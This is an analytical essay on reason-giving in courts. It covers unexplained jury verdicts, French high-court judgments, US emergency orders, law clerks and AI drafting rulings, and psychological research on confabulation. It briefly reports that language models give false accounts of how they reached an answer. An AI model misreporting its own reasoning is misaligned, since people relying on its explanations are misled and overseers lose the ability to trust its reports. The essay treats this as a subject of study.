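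The consistency still benefits defendants. Under the five judges, a man's sentence could be five times as long depending on who heard his case. Under the model, it would always be 7 years, though that consistency wouldn't explain why he got 7 years rather than 6.

### Whether the rules leave the result open

The realists' logical claim was that the available rules often permit more than one result. GPT-5's perfect score counts against an extreme version of this claim, held by few realists, in which rules never settle anything. Wyoming's rule plainly selects one state's law. The researchers also had to use a case whose answer they could fix in advance, so the experiment could not show how often cases have such answers.

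Even if a model gives the same answer every time, the law may allow others. The New York magistrate who discharged almost nobody charged with intoxication was also very consistent. The evidence for a single answer would be stronger if many models from different companies reached the same result and none could write a respectable argument for the opposite one.

Language models apparently give different answers to some questions. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, who works for a legal software company, argues that choosing a language model for legal work amounts to choosing among competing philosophies of contract. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which model they used, check important advice against several models, and consider naming a "model of record" in the contract. Parties would have little reason to name one if every model interpreted their contract the same way.

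*JusticeAxis* (2026) places a model's judgment in a criminal case on a scale between rigid rule-following and discretion with no legal basis, and scores it against three reference answers written by lawyers. This avoids assuming that one answer is right. Larger and smaller models failed in different ways.

Katz and Zamir's results are the most useful here for the realists. The same model, given the same facts and rules, tended towards one result when told to follow the law and another when told to do justice. In the earlier example, a man missed his second hearing because his daughter was dying, but the law excuses only the defendant's own illness. A court will probably keep him in jail if it tells its model to follow the law, and will probably send him home if it tells the model to do what is just. The written reasons would cite the missed hearings in the first case and his daughter's illness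 in the second. In both cases, the instruction would be an operative reason for the result, but he could read the whole judgment without learning that the instruction existed.

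## Verdicts and judgments given with few or no reasons

Legal systems that require judges to give reasons also accept several kinds of decision with few reasons or none. An English jury that convicts a man of murder, for example, gives no reasons, not even which witnesses it believed, yet the verdict binds him as firmly as a long written judgment would. Anyone who argues that algorithms should give reasons because courts do has to account for these exceptions, and for what the law relies on instead.

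### Why juries don't explain themselves

A *general verdict* answers the whole question of guilt without separating the facts from the law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) reproduces an instruction that Belgian jury foremen used to read out before deliberations and that was also displayed in large type in the jury room. Under this instruction, jurors did not have to explain how they had reached their personal conviction. They only had to ask themselves, "Are you inwardly convinced?"

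Several governments defended such verdicts in that case. The Belgian government argued that jurors come from the people and represent them, so the make-up of the jury is the main safeguard against arbitrary justice. The French government said that jurors judge by conscience, from evidence they have heard in court, and not by legal rules of proof. The Irish government argued that jurors deliberate in secret so that they can speak frankly, and that making them explain their verdict would change the nature of jury trial.

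Lay jurors can give some reasons for a verdict without revealing who said what, as they do in Spain. A Spanish jury lists the facts it considers proved and not proved and briefly explains which evidence led it to those findings. The record of its discussions avoids identifying individual jurors.

### Four questions about Richard Taxquet

In 2003, Taxquet and seven other people went on trial in Liège for murdering a Belgian honorary minister and attempting to murder the minister's partner. The trial lasted more than two months. The jury then answered 32 questions, four of them about whether Taxquet was guilty of each crime and whether each was premeditated. It answered "yes" to all four, and he received a twenty-year prison sentence.

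The question about the murder covered several ways of taking part: committing the crime, giving help without which it could not have happened, or inciting it through gifts, threats, a speech or a publication. Suppose four of the twelve jurors thought that Taxquet had helped, four that he had paid for the killing and four that he had threatened someone into it. All twelve could truthfully answer "yes", although only four would agree on any one account of what he did.

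The European Court held that the right to a fair trial, under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, does not oblige jurors to give reasons. But the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. The presiding judge can make this possible by directing the jury on the law and the evidence, and by putting precise questions to it. The European Court also takes account of any appeal open to the accused.

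Taxquet did not have enough of any of these safeguards. The indictment came before the trial and did not identify the evidence against him. The questions put to the jury used the same wording for every defendant. The court contrasted them with the 768 questions the jury answered in the French trial of Maurice Papon, a wartime official. Belgium also allowed an appeal only on points of law.

An anonymous informer had accused Taxquet, and because the jury gave no reasons, nobody could tell whether it had relied on the accusation. Police officers told the court that their informer was not one of the defendants. In 2006, a co-defendant said on television that he had been the informer, had passed on another co-defendant's accusations, and had received three million francs (about €74,000) from the state. Belgium's Court of Cassation faced a similar problem in another case in 2009. The law required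 other evidence to support an anonymous witness's testimony, but the jury had answered only "yes", so the judges could not check that it had any.

Directions help because the accused hears them too. If a judge tells jurors to convict only if they are sure that a certain witness was truthful, a guilty verdict implies that they believed her, provided they followed the direction. Precise questions help in a similar way. Suppose a lay panel in the invented bail case had to answer three questions: did the man miss the first hearing without an excuse, did he miss the second without an excuse, and is he unlikely to return? If the answers are "no", "yes" and "yes", he knows that the panel accepted his hospital letter for the first hearing but still thought he was unlikely to return.

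He doesn't know whether his address influenced the third answer. The European Court of Human Rights objected that Taxquet could not find out which evidence had "ultimately caused the jury" to convict him. That objection concerns operative reasons, but putting precise questions to jurors reveals only what they found, not why. According to an article summarised by ECHR Blog (2011), the ruling seemed to leave the traditional jury alone but contained remarks that could threaten it. Few juries could meet the Court's test if judges took "caused" literally.

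### What counts as understanding a verdict

The European Court of Human Rights applied its test more leniently in *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016). Geneviève Lhermitte had killed her five children in 2007 and then tried to kill herself. She admitted the killings, and the dispute was about whether she had been responsible for them. Three psychiatrists appointed by the investigating judge first reported that severe depression had impaired her judgment without destroying it. During the trial, her own psychiatrist produced two letters she had written to him in the weeks before the killings. The three experts re-examined the case and unanimously concluded that she had been unable to control her actions. The jury convicted her anyway, and she received a life sentence.

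She complained that nobody had explained why the jury disagreed with the experts. The judges in Strasbourg found no violation, by ten votes to seven. The majority said that a guilty verdict necessarily implied that the jury thought her responsible, which is true but only repeats the jury's decision. The majority also relied on the sentencing judgment, which mentioned her resolve and said she had acted in "cold blood". The Belgian Court of Cassation had treated this passage as the reason for finding her responsible.

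Three professional judges had drafted that passage to justify the sentence. They had not attended the jury's deliberations on guilt, although the jurors later joined them to decide the sentence. The Belgian government explained the verdict differently, suggesting that the first psychiatric report might have convinced the jurors and that they had made up their minds before the second arrived. If so, the explanation based on cold blood was a rationalization, and the jury had ignored the best evidence in her favour. The seven dissenters thought this suggestion should count heavily towards finding a violation. They also found it hard to accept that people who did not take part in a decision could supply the reasons for it.

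The dissenting judges' objection is strong if Lhermitte was entitled to the reasons that actually led the jury to its verdict. The majority has a better case if she was entitled only to know what the jury had found and to see that the evidence could support it. She was the only defendant, and the trial had focused on one disputed issue, so she knew much more precisely than Taxquet what the jury had decided against her.

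### Reasons written for a jury

By then, Belgium and France had begun to require written reasons from their assize courts, which try the most serious crimes with the help of jurors. Under a Belgian law of 2009, the jury reached its verdict alone, and the professional judges then joined it to write down the main reasons. Sverre Erik Jebens, one of the judges in Taxquet's case, doubted that reasons written this way would truly reflect the jurors' opinion. Since 2016, Belgian judges have taken part in the deliberations on guilt, though only the jurors vote.

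French judges already deliberated and voted with the jurors when a 2011 law began requiring one of the judges to write a statement of the main evidence that persuaded the court on each charge. The judge normally writes it at once, but has up to three days in complex cases. In 2015, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a one-page statement in bullet points. The judge who wrote it had heard the discussion, unlike the judges who drafted Lhermitte's sentence. But a judge cannot tell from the discussion alone why each person voted as they did, and the statement has to give the reasons of the whole court.

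### One sentence from the highest court

France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, traditionally wrote each judgment as a single sentence. Clauses beginning "whereas" cited the statute, described what the lower court had done and stated whether this was lawful, and the order came last. The judges did not discuss rival readings of the statute or record dissents. A reader could easily have concluded that the judges thought deduction settled everything, much like the view that the realists attributed to formalists.

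The law professor Mitchel Lasser disagreed. In *Anticipating Three Models of Judicial Control, Debate and Legitimacy* (2003), and more fully in a book the following year, he compared the French court with the US Supreme Court and the European Court of Justice, and argued that a much longer debate lay behind each short French judgment. A reporting judge studied the case and drafted possible solutions, and an *advocate general*, an independent legal officer, recommended a result. Both wrote openly about fairness, social needs and the consequences of each solution, but the public rarely saw these papers. According to Lasser, the French trusted the court because the state selected and trained its judges carefully and because those judges argued among themselves. Americans, he thought, expected a judge to persuade the public in a signed opinion.

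The judges in Strasbourg did not find this trust sufficient. In 1998, they ruled against France because the advocate general received the reporting judge's full report and draft judgment before the hearing, but the parties did not. Lasser recounts that Belgium, Portugal and the Netherlands, whose supreme courts had copied the French model, also lost fair-trial cases, and that the rulings deeply divided French lawyers. Private debate may improve a decision, but it prevents the losing side from responding to the arguments made there.

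In October 2019, the Cour de cassation stopped writing each judgment as a single sentence. It now uses ordinary prose with numbered paragraphs. In important cases, such as those that overturn earlier rulings, it also gives fuller reasons and refers to its own precedents. The reform brings some of the hidden debate into the judgment, but the judges still publish one collective opinion, so readers don't learn who disagreed.

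### Orders without opinions

American appeal courts, though known for long opinions, decide many cases in a line or two. *Downright Indifference* (2020) examined one week of rulings by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in appeals that people had brought without lawyers. Only 21 of the 69 rulings showed any independent reasoning. In the rest, the court affirmed "for the reasons stated by the district court" or simply found "no error". A losing party can at least look up the district court's reasons, but a bare finding of "no error" gives no sign that anyone considered the appeal, even though appeals exist so that new judges can take a second look at a case.

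The US Supreme Court decides about 50 to 80 cases a year after full argument and issues thousands of other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026). Many of these orders decline to hear a case, which leaves the lower court's ruling and its reasons in place. Emergency orders are more troubling because they can suspend a ruling that a lower court has explained at length. In PBS News' *Kagan criticizes fellow justices over lack of explanation in recent Supreme Court*, a reporter recalls that emergency requests were once mostly last-minute attempts to stop executions, which gave the justices only hours to act.

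The federal government now uses the procedure routinely. It filed eight emergency applications in the sixteen years of the George W. Bush and Obama administrations and 32 under Trump in 2025 alone, according to a count by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, cited by ProPublica. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026) reported in March that the administration had won 80% of the more than 30 applications decided over the previous year, usually with little or no explanation from the Court. Reader Supported News' *Supreme Court Keeps Ruling in Trump's Favor, but Doesn't Say Why* reports that the law professor Stephen Vladeck counted seven wholly unexplained rulings for the administration in one ten-week period in 2025. About as many emergency orders in that period came with at least a little explanation.

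The 80% figure doesn't prove that the justices favour the administration. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* points out that the administration's lawyers choose which defeats to take to the Supreme Court, and that its opponents often sue in courts they expect to be friendly. Either practice could produce many wins without any bias. When the Court publishes no reasons, critics can't examine its legal reasoning in each case and have to count wins instead. Those totals have the same weakness as Frank's figures for the New York magistrates.

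Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett defend leaving orders unexplained because explaining a preliminary view may "create a lock-in effect", as reported in NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge*. Liu's motorcycle experiment gives this some support, since judges who wrote reasons after deciding were more confident than those who wrote them first. But Schauer valued reasons partly because they commit the judge who gives them. Vladeck, in *220. Ideology and Shadow Docket Precedent*, objects that the Supreme Court expects lower courts to follow its unexplained orders, so those judges must guess at the reasons. It seems unreasonable to bind other courts in other cases to a view that is too preliminary to publish.

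Justice Elena Kagan has also criticised the lack of explanation. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson has complained that "scratch-paper" orders fail to acknowledge the harm they can cause (Berg, *Justice Jackson Slams Court's 'Oblivious' Emergency Orders*, April 2026).

### When silence may be better

Mathilde Cohen made a more general case for sometimes withholding reasons in *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons* (2015). She accepts that reasons matter, but argues that giving them can conflict with other things courts should care about, including efficiency, clear guidance and sincerity. A hurried explanation, for example, can mislead later courts. Sincerity usually favours giving reasons, but it can also favour withholding them. The three appeal judges in the earlier example shared no reason for refusing bail, but they could all honestly sign an order that read only "appeal dismissed".

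That order avoids giving a false reason, but it gives the man no explanation. Cohen's argument is stronger where the reasons a court would otherwise write are worthless. In *Reason-Giving in Court Practice*, an earlier study of immigration cases in a French administrative court, she found that reasons often failed to deliver the democratic benefits theorists claim for them.

Zamir proposes in *With no reason* that the parties to a civil dispute be allowed to agree to a ruling without reasons, if the court approves. This answers the complaint that withholding reasons wrongs the loser, because the loser has consented. But few litigants may want this, since nobody accepted a similar offer from Ginsburg's court.

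### What could stand in for an algorithm's reasons

Where reasons are missing, the law leans on who decides, how the case reaches them, how many must agree and who can look again.

| Decision | Selection | Procedure | Number of deciders | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional jury verdict | Members of the public | Evidence in open court, directions, sometimes precise questions | Often twelve | Full appeal in some countries, points of law only in others |
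| Old-style Cour de cassation judgment | Career judges | Written report and advocate general's opinion | A panel | No higher French court |
| US summary affirmance | Appointed judges | An earlier decision by a trial court | Usually three | Very rarely the Supreme Court |
| US emergency order | Appointed justices | Short written arguments, usually no hearing | Up to nine | The same court may consider the case fully later |

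Some of these substitutes are also possible for automated decisions. A court can't draw a program from the public as it draws jurors, but it can test the program on thousands of old cases before using it. Nobody can test a jury this way, because it sits only once. If the tests show that the bail model wrongly refuses three defendants in every hundred, the court can decide whether to use it. But the man with the score of 0.62 can't tell from that error rate whether he was wrongly refused.

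Adding deciders helps less with AI models than with jurors. Twelve jurors may notice different things and argue about them, but twelve copies of the bail model would all give 0.62 and recommend refusing bail. Models from different developers might give usefully different results, unless they had learned the same mistake from the same past rulings.

Precise questions would be easier to adapt. Engineers could make a program decide separately whether each absence was excused and whether the man is likely to return, and then calculate its recommendation only from those answers. He would know which finding to dispute. The postcode could still affect the answer about his return, so the questions would only narrow his search. There is also less reason to keep a program's workings secret than a jury's deliberations, which are private so that jurors can speak frankly.

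A fresh hearing may be the best substitute. If the man can appear the next morning before a judge who has not seen his score, he can produce the hospital letter and argue his case without knowing what produced the score. An appeal limited to whether the program ran as designed would leave him in Taxquet's position, because it would not re-examine the facts. But courts often adopt such programs to reduce the number of hearings, and giving a fresh one to everybody who asks would undo much of that reduction.

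## Opinions written by law clerks or by AI

When the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Geneviève Lhermitte, the dissenting judges found it hard to accept that people who took no part in a decision could supply the reasons for it. In American courts, *law clerks* routinely write the reasons for decisions they have no vote in. Clerks are mostly recent law graduates who work for one judge for a year or two. Judges can now also use a language model to write the reasons.

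### How chambers divide the work

Judges' habits differ, but an appeal often goes roughly like this. Before the hearing, a clerk reads the file and writes the judge a memo, which may recommend a result. After the hearing, the judges on the panel vote, and one of them takes responsibility for the opinion. She tells a clerk who won and why, in varying detail, and the clerk writes a draft. The judge rewrites the draft or changes a few words, then sends it to her colleagues.

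A clerk can influence the result through the memo and the reasons through the draft opinion. The published opinion shows neither influence, because it carries only the judge's name.

Outsiders don't see the drafts, so researchers have looked for signs of clerks in the finished prose. In 2005, Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati tried to infer from writing style which federal appeals judges wrote their own opinions. Jeffrey Rosenthal and Albert Yoon later looked for similar evidence in US Supreme Court opinions by counting function words, such as "the", "of" and "which". Writers choose these words with little thought, and the subject of a case affects their frequency much less than it affects that of words like "patent" or "murder". A justice who writes alone should use them at a fairly steady rate. If several clerks share the drafting and new ones replace them every year, the rates should vary more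 from one opinion to the next.

With few exceptions, the justices then on the Court varied more in writing style than their predecessors had. Rosenthal and Yoon concluded that justices were increasingly relying on their clerks to write opinions. That inference is reasonable, but a justice whose own style varies would look the same as one with several ghostwriters, and a justice who edits heavily could hide the clerks' writing altogether. The method also measures who chose the small words, which is weak evidence of who chose the argument. A judge might work out all the reasoning and have her clerk write it up, or write the whole opinion herself using an argument from the clerk's memo.

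### Whose reasons they are

The usual defence of this practice is that a judge who signs a draft makes its reasons her own, even if she didn't write them. The draft has no legal force until she adopts it, and she can remove anything she disagrees with before then. She is responsible for everything in the opinion she signs.

A judge who adopts the reasons in a draft by a clerk or an AI has a good answer to some complaints. Wasserstrom cared only whether sound reasons support a ruling, so he would not need to ask who wrote them. The judge can also meet Schwartzman's standard of sincerity, because she can believe reasons she didn't write. But the reasons she adopts may not be the ones that led her to the ruling.

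Suppose the judge in the invented bail case refuses bail because of the two missed court dates and tells her clerk only the result. The clerk writes up the missed dates and adds that the charge is serious, which the judge had not considered. The judge reads the draft, agrees that the charge would be enough by itself, and signs. She sincerely believes both grounds, but only the missed dates led her to refuse. If the man had produced hospital letters for both absences before she decided, she would have released him. If he produces them now, she will probably refuse again because of the seriousness of the charge, which the clerk added.

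Delegating the writing also makes it a weaker test of the decision. A clerk may discover that the result "won't write", meaning that no sound opinion can be written to support it, and a confident clerk will tell the judge. But the clerk already knows who is supposed to win, and one who is a year out of law school may prefer to find some way to justify the result.

In an experiment in Liu's 2018 article, judges who delegated the writing of their reasons did not get the benefit that Liu reported for judges who wrote their own, and delegating reinforced their bias. A likely explanation is that a writer who is given the result makes the best case for it, and the judge then reads a good argument for what she already felt. One experiment can't settle this, but if the finding holds up, it weakens the usual defence of clerks, which relies on the judge to read the draft critically.

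### What the judge asks for

Much depends on what the judge tells the drafter, whether a clerk or a language model. The table lists three instructions she might give in the bail case.

| Instruction | Who chooses the result | Who chooses the ground |
|---|---|---|
| "Refuse bail because he missed two court dates" | The judge | The judge |
| "Refuse bail" | The judge | The drafter |
| "Read the file and draft a ruling" | The drafter, unless the judge objects | The drafter |

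A ruling can accurately describe a judge's decision even if she wrote none of it, provided she supplied both the result and the reason for it. Lord Justice Colin Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, used ChatGPT in much this way. He said publicly in 2023 that he had asked it to summarise an area of law and had put the paragraph in a judgment. *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) quotes him explaining that he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same thing himself. Because he knew the law, he was well placed to notice a mistake.

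An instruction to "refuse bail" gives the drafter more freedom. The judge may have reacted to the defendant's address without noticing it, and the drafter, unaware of this, will find the missed court dates in the file and cite them. The result is a rationalization that nobody involved recognises as one. A clerk might ask the judge why she is refusing. A language model will normally just write the ruling, and if the draft is unconvincing, she can get another in a minute. Engineers could cap the number of attempts in the two-module system that Brożek and colleagues proposed, but a judge using a chatbot has no limit unless she sets one.

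Some requests fall between asking for wording and asking for a result. In two concurring opinions, Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court openly experimented with asking language models what key terms mean, which looks like consulting a dictionary. But in the Canadian dispute over whether a woman was an "occupant" of her parked car, asking a model what the word means would come very close to asking it which insurer should pay.

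The defence that a judge adopts the draft also depends on her reading it. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, acknowledged in letters to Senator Charles Grassley that their staff had used AI to prepare orders containing serious errors. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and a clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Both judges said the orders had gone out before their chambers' usual review, and both withdrew them. Until then, each order carried a judge's name and authority, although nobody had properly checked it.

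It is hard to tell how common AI drafting is. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, cites research from Northwestern University suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work, which could mean anything from looking up cases to writing rulings. A criminal court in Rotterdam has piloted AI drafting. According to Avery, German courts use systems that sort cases, extract facts and assemble draft judgments. These systems are mostly useful where judges have to write nearly the same ruling repeatedly, and in those cases the judge's reasons are often clear.

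### Asking for the result

A judge who tells an AI model to read the file and draft a ruling still has the final say. But if she would sign a competent draft for either result, the model has in effect made the decision. Suppose she would do so in 60 of every 100 bail cases, because the law allows both results and neither seems wrong to her. In those 60 cases, the model's draft determines whether the defendant goes to jail or goes home. The judge's actual reason for the result is that the model proposed it and she saw nothing wrong with it, but the ruling will cite something else, such as the defendant's missed court dates.

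The American Arbitration Association, which provides private dispute resolution, has launched an arbitration service in which a human reviews and validates what an AI produces. Suttle quotes one of its executives as saying the idea is to "let the AI lead". People who choose such a service know what they are getting, which removes one objection, but parties who chose a human arbitrator have an obvious complaint if a program did the work instead. Suttle reports that in 2026 the courts in Quebec annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be substantially AI-drafted.

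When a model supplies the result, anything that influences the model can influence the ruling. Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis tested how much the quality of the advocates matters. They took real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, from Ireland, England and Wales, and the US federal courts, and extracted the facts and legal issues. Four language models of varying quality then wrote the best arguments they could for each side. Suttle and Lillis randomly assigned these advocates to the two sides and had other models decide the cases, 24,000 times in all.

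The stronger advocate won significantly more than half the time with all 20 of the models or set-ups that acted as judge. If only the merits counted, it would have won about half the time, because it would argue the weaker side as often as the better one. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% of the time before the least persuadable judge and more than 90% before the most persuadable. Swapping the two advocates would therefore change a side's chance of winning, on average, by 26 percentage points before the least persuadable judge and by more than 80 points before the most persuadable.

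Some of this is how a court is supposed to work, since judges ought to find good arguments more convincing than bad ones. Even the real judges had split in these appeals. Suttle also points out that nobody knows whether human judges would be harder to sway, because finding out would require running the experiment on them. Still, in many of these simulated cases one side lost because its opponent had a better advocate, and a ruling written by the model would discuss only the arguments.

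The same model can also reach different conclusions from the same facts and law. Suttle cites work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who found that this often happens on hard legal questions. A judge who asks once gets one answer with confident reasons. If she asked ten times and got six refusals and four releases, she would at least know that the case was a close one for the model. She would also have respectable drafts for both results and would have to choose between them herself.

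### Whether anyone has listened

Better checking could in principle resolve most of the worries raised so far about AI drafting. Avery calls such problems "easy", meaning that we can imagine a solution, however difficult it is to carry out. His "hard" problem is whether a machine-written text can have the authority of law at all, even if it is word for word what a good judge would have written.

One argument that it can't starts from deliberation. On this view, which Avery traces from Aristotle to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, law is a practice in which people give one another reasons and take responsibility for them. Avery's example is a woman who contests a fine in court. A program could process her statement, apply the rules perfectly and send her a correct written answer. But at a hearing, somebody is supposed to listen to her, work out what she means and take responsibility for the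 reply, and a program can't do this.

Avery also uses an argument from the law professor Joshua Davis that hard legal questions require moral judgment. Davis thinks such judgment takes a conscious person who can hold a reason as her own, change her mind when shown a better one, and accept blame. Some philosophers doubt that human consciousness is what we take it to be, so its absence in a program may matter less than Davis thinks. Avery replies that people at least treat reasons as their own and accept responsibility for them.

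Both arguments are much stronger against using a machine to decide cases than against using one to draft opinions. If the judge listened to the woman, rejected her account and told a model exactly why, she got the hearing she was promised, and the judge can be blamed for the decision. If the judge instead spent two minutes approving a draft that a model had produced from her statement, it is hard to say that anyone listened to her.

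We think a judge can leave the writing to someone else if she has worked through the grounds closely enough to notice when one of them fails. A stricter view is that whoever decides a case must also work out its justification, and that a text that only sounds like a judgment isn't one. Taken literally, this would also rule out many opinions that clerks have drafted, and few courts would accept that.

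Avery also ran an experiment on how the public reacts to courts using AI. Participants read about a court ruling on the permitted uses of a public park. In one version the court relied on its own deliberation, in another it used AI for legal research, and in a third it had AI do both the research and the drafting and merely approved the result. The text of the ruling was the same in all three. Participants thought the AI-drafted ruling had significantly less moral authority, was less able to influence people's moral beliefs and was less connected to society's norms. Using AI only for research also lowered the ratings, but by less. Avery found a similar pattern for legislation.

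He uses these results to answer the claim that AI is only a new kind of law clerk. He argues that if readers respect a ruling less even when AI only did the research, keeping a human in charge doesn't solve the problem. But the experiment, as he describes it, had no version in which a clerk wrote the opinion. Participants might have been nearly as disappointed to learn that a recent graduate had drafted it and the judge had merely approved it. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much they objected to AI and how much to a judge not doing her own work.

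Public reactions also differ between groups. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) cites a study by Anna Fine and colleagues in which Black participants rated judges who used AI notably higher for legitimacy and fair procedure than White and Hispanic participants did. *JudgeGPT* suggests that people from groups with a history of unequal treatment may see AI as a way to reduce judges' bias. Avery cautions that the studies he relies on are few, use surveys and have modest samples.

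If his finding is right, courts that want people to respect their rulings have an unfortunate incentive not to disclose that they use AI, just as published opinions rarely mention the clerk. The wording of the ruling in his study never changed, so participants could have rated it lower only because they knew how the court had produced it.

### Brazil's rule

Brazil has tried to allow AI drafting while forbidding AI decisions. Its judges have a strong reason to want help. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the country's courts had about 83.8 million cases open in 2023, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. That leaves about 56 minutes per ruling in an eight-hour day, without counting the time judges also need for interim orders.

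Several Brazilian courts have built their own drafting tools. The Supreme Court's program, MARIA, writes summaries and headnotes that the justices can edit. In Rio de Janeiro, a state court's assistant called ASSIS drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings. Under a March 2025 resolution that governs all such tools, judges may use generative AI to summarise documents, transcribe hearings and help with drafting, but must review the output before it goes into a ruling. They may not base a ruling on it alone or ask it what to decide.

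This is the right place to draw the line, but it is hard to enforce. A judge who asks for a draft ruling on a file, without saying who should win, has not literally asked the program what to decide. But the draft has to include a result, and with less than an hour for the whole case, she may find it easier to agree with it. The rule would be clearer if a judge had to enter the result and her main ground for it before the program would produce a draft.

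The program could then keep a record of what she entered, which courts don't usually have for a conversation between a judge and her clerk. If the man in the bail case later claimed that a machine had jailed him, the record might show that the judge typed "refuse, two missed court dates" before any draft existed. That would be better evidence of her reasons than a polished opinion, though it couldn't show whether his address had already influenced her decision.

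## Invented explanations in people and in language models

A judge who types "refuse, two missed court dates" before a program drafts her ruling may be honest and still wrong about why she refused. A *confabulation* is a false account of one's own reasons, given without intent to deceive. Language models also give false accounts of how they reached an answer. Psychologists have been collecting evidence since at least 1931 that people cannot always give the real reasons for their decisions, though those who object to automated decisions often assume that a human could have.

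### Stockings, cords and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered the best-known evidence. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position when asked to explain the choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

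These shoppers may not have invented everything. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers tend to hold off on choosing the first items they see. If that habit made the last pair seem finer, a shopper who said "this one feels finer" was describing a real impression but was wrong about its cause. Similarly, the judges may have found an argument more convincing because they sympathized with the Croat defendant.

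In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had got the idea, people gave answers such as "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor reported imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

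Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons report what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than observing their own thinking. They are therefore right when the true cause is obvious. On this account, the bail judge cites the missed dates because they are a well-known ground for refusing bail. She will often be correct, but she would give the same reason if she had refused because of the man's address.

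Most of these studies compare groups, so they cannot show which individuals explained their answers wrongly. In another of them, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which were expected to make them answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway, so their explanations may be right.

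### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect when an individual invents an explanation. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

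Participants noticed only 13% of 354 swaps at the time, or at most 26% including those they said afterwards that they had noticed. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but kept quiet out of politeness.

People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, which can't have been the reason for their choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen. One praised a smile while looking at a solemn face, so some memory of the original reason had survived.

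A fluent and confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that somebody knows why they made a choice. But the experiment doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false. A judge who refused a man bail would surely notice if a draft granted it, but she might not notice if the draft gave a reason for refusal that she had never considered, like the seriousness of the charge that the clerk added in the earlier example.

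### The case for self-knowledge

Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When critics reanalysed one study, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, they found clear evidence that its participants had access to what had influenced them.

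Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the most constructive reply. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes their 1984 view that verbal reports should "reassume their position as a rich source of data". They trusted what people say while solving a problem more than how they explain themselves afterwards, because someone thinking aloud only has to say what is in mind at that moment. If they are right, the notes a judge makes while reading the file are better evidence of her thinking than the opinion she writes weeks later. A language model's chain of thought also comes before its answer, so it looks more like thinking aloud than explaining afterwards, which is partly why researchers hoped it would be reliable.

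### What invented reasons might be for

In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people mostly reason afterward, to persuade others. He compared the person reasoning to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge seeking the truth. In an earlier study, Haidt and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many people called this wrong and gave reasons such as birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out those harms, many dropped the reason but still said the act was wrong. Later critics found that people often didn't believe the story could be so harmless, so the reasons they first gave may have been their real ones.

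Frank thought people drop a conclusion they can't support. Haidt's interviews suggest that many keep it and say they just know. A judge can't write that in an opinion, so the duty to publish reasons may restrain her in a way that ordinary conversation does not.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that reasoning evolved for arguing with others. If so, people are likely to be biased and undemanding when they produce arguments for their own side, and much better at finding flaws in other people's arguments. This is a good reason to have lawyers on both sides of a case and several judges on a panel. A judge working alone has to find the flaws in her own draft, which she is likely to do less well.

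Fiery Cushman went further in 2020 and argued that rationalization can be useful. People often act from habit, instinct or social custom, which can contain good sense that nobody has put into words. A person can recover some of that sense by working out which beliefs and aims would have made the act reasonable, and then adopting them. Suppose a new judge orders released defendants to report to the police each week because her older colleagues do. When asked why, she says that reporting reminds defendants of their court dates. That was not her reason, but it may be why the custom works, and it could lead her to try reminders by text message.

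People seem to adopt preferences in this way. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed participants the same pairs of faces a second time. Participants were more likely to choose a face they had first rejected if a card trick had made them believe they had picked it. But if the older judges adopted their custom out of contempt for poor defendants, the new judge would be giving their prejudice a respectable justification.

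### The same test on language models

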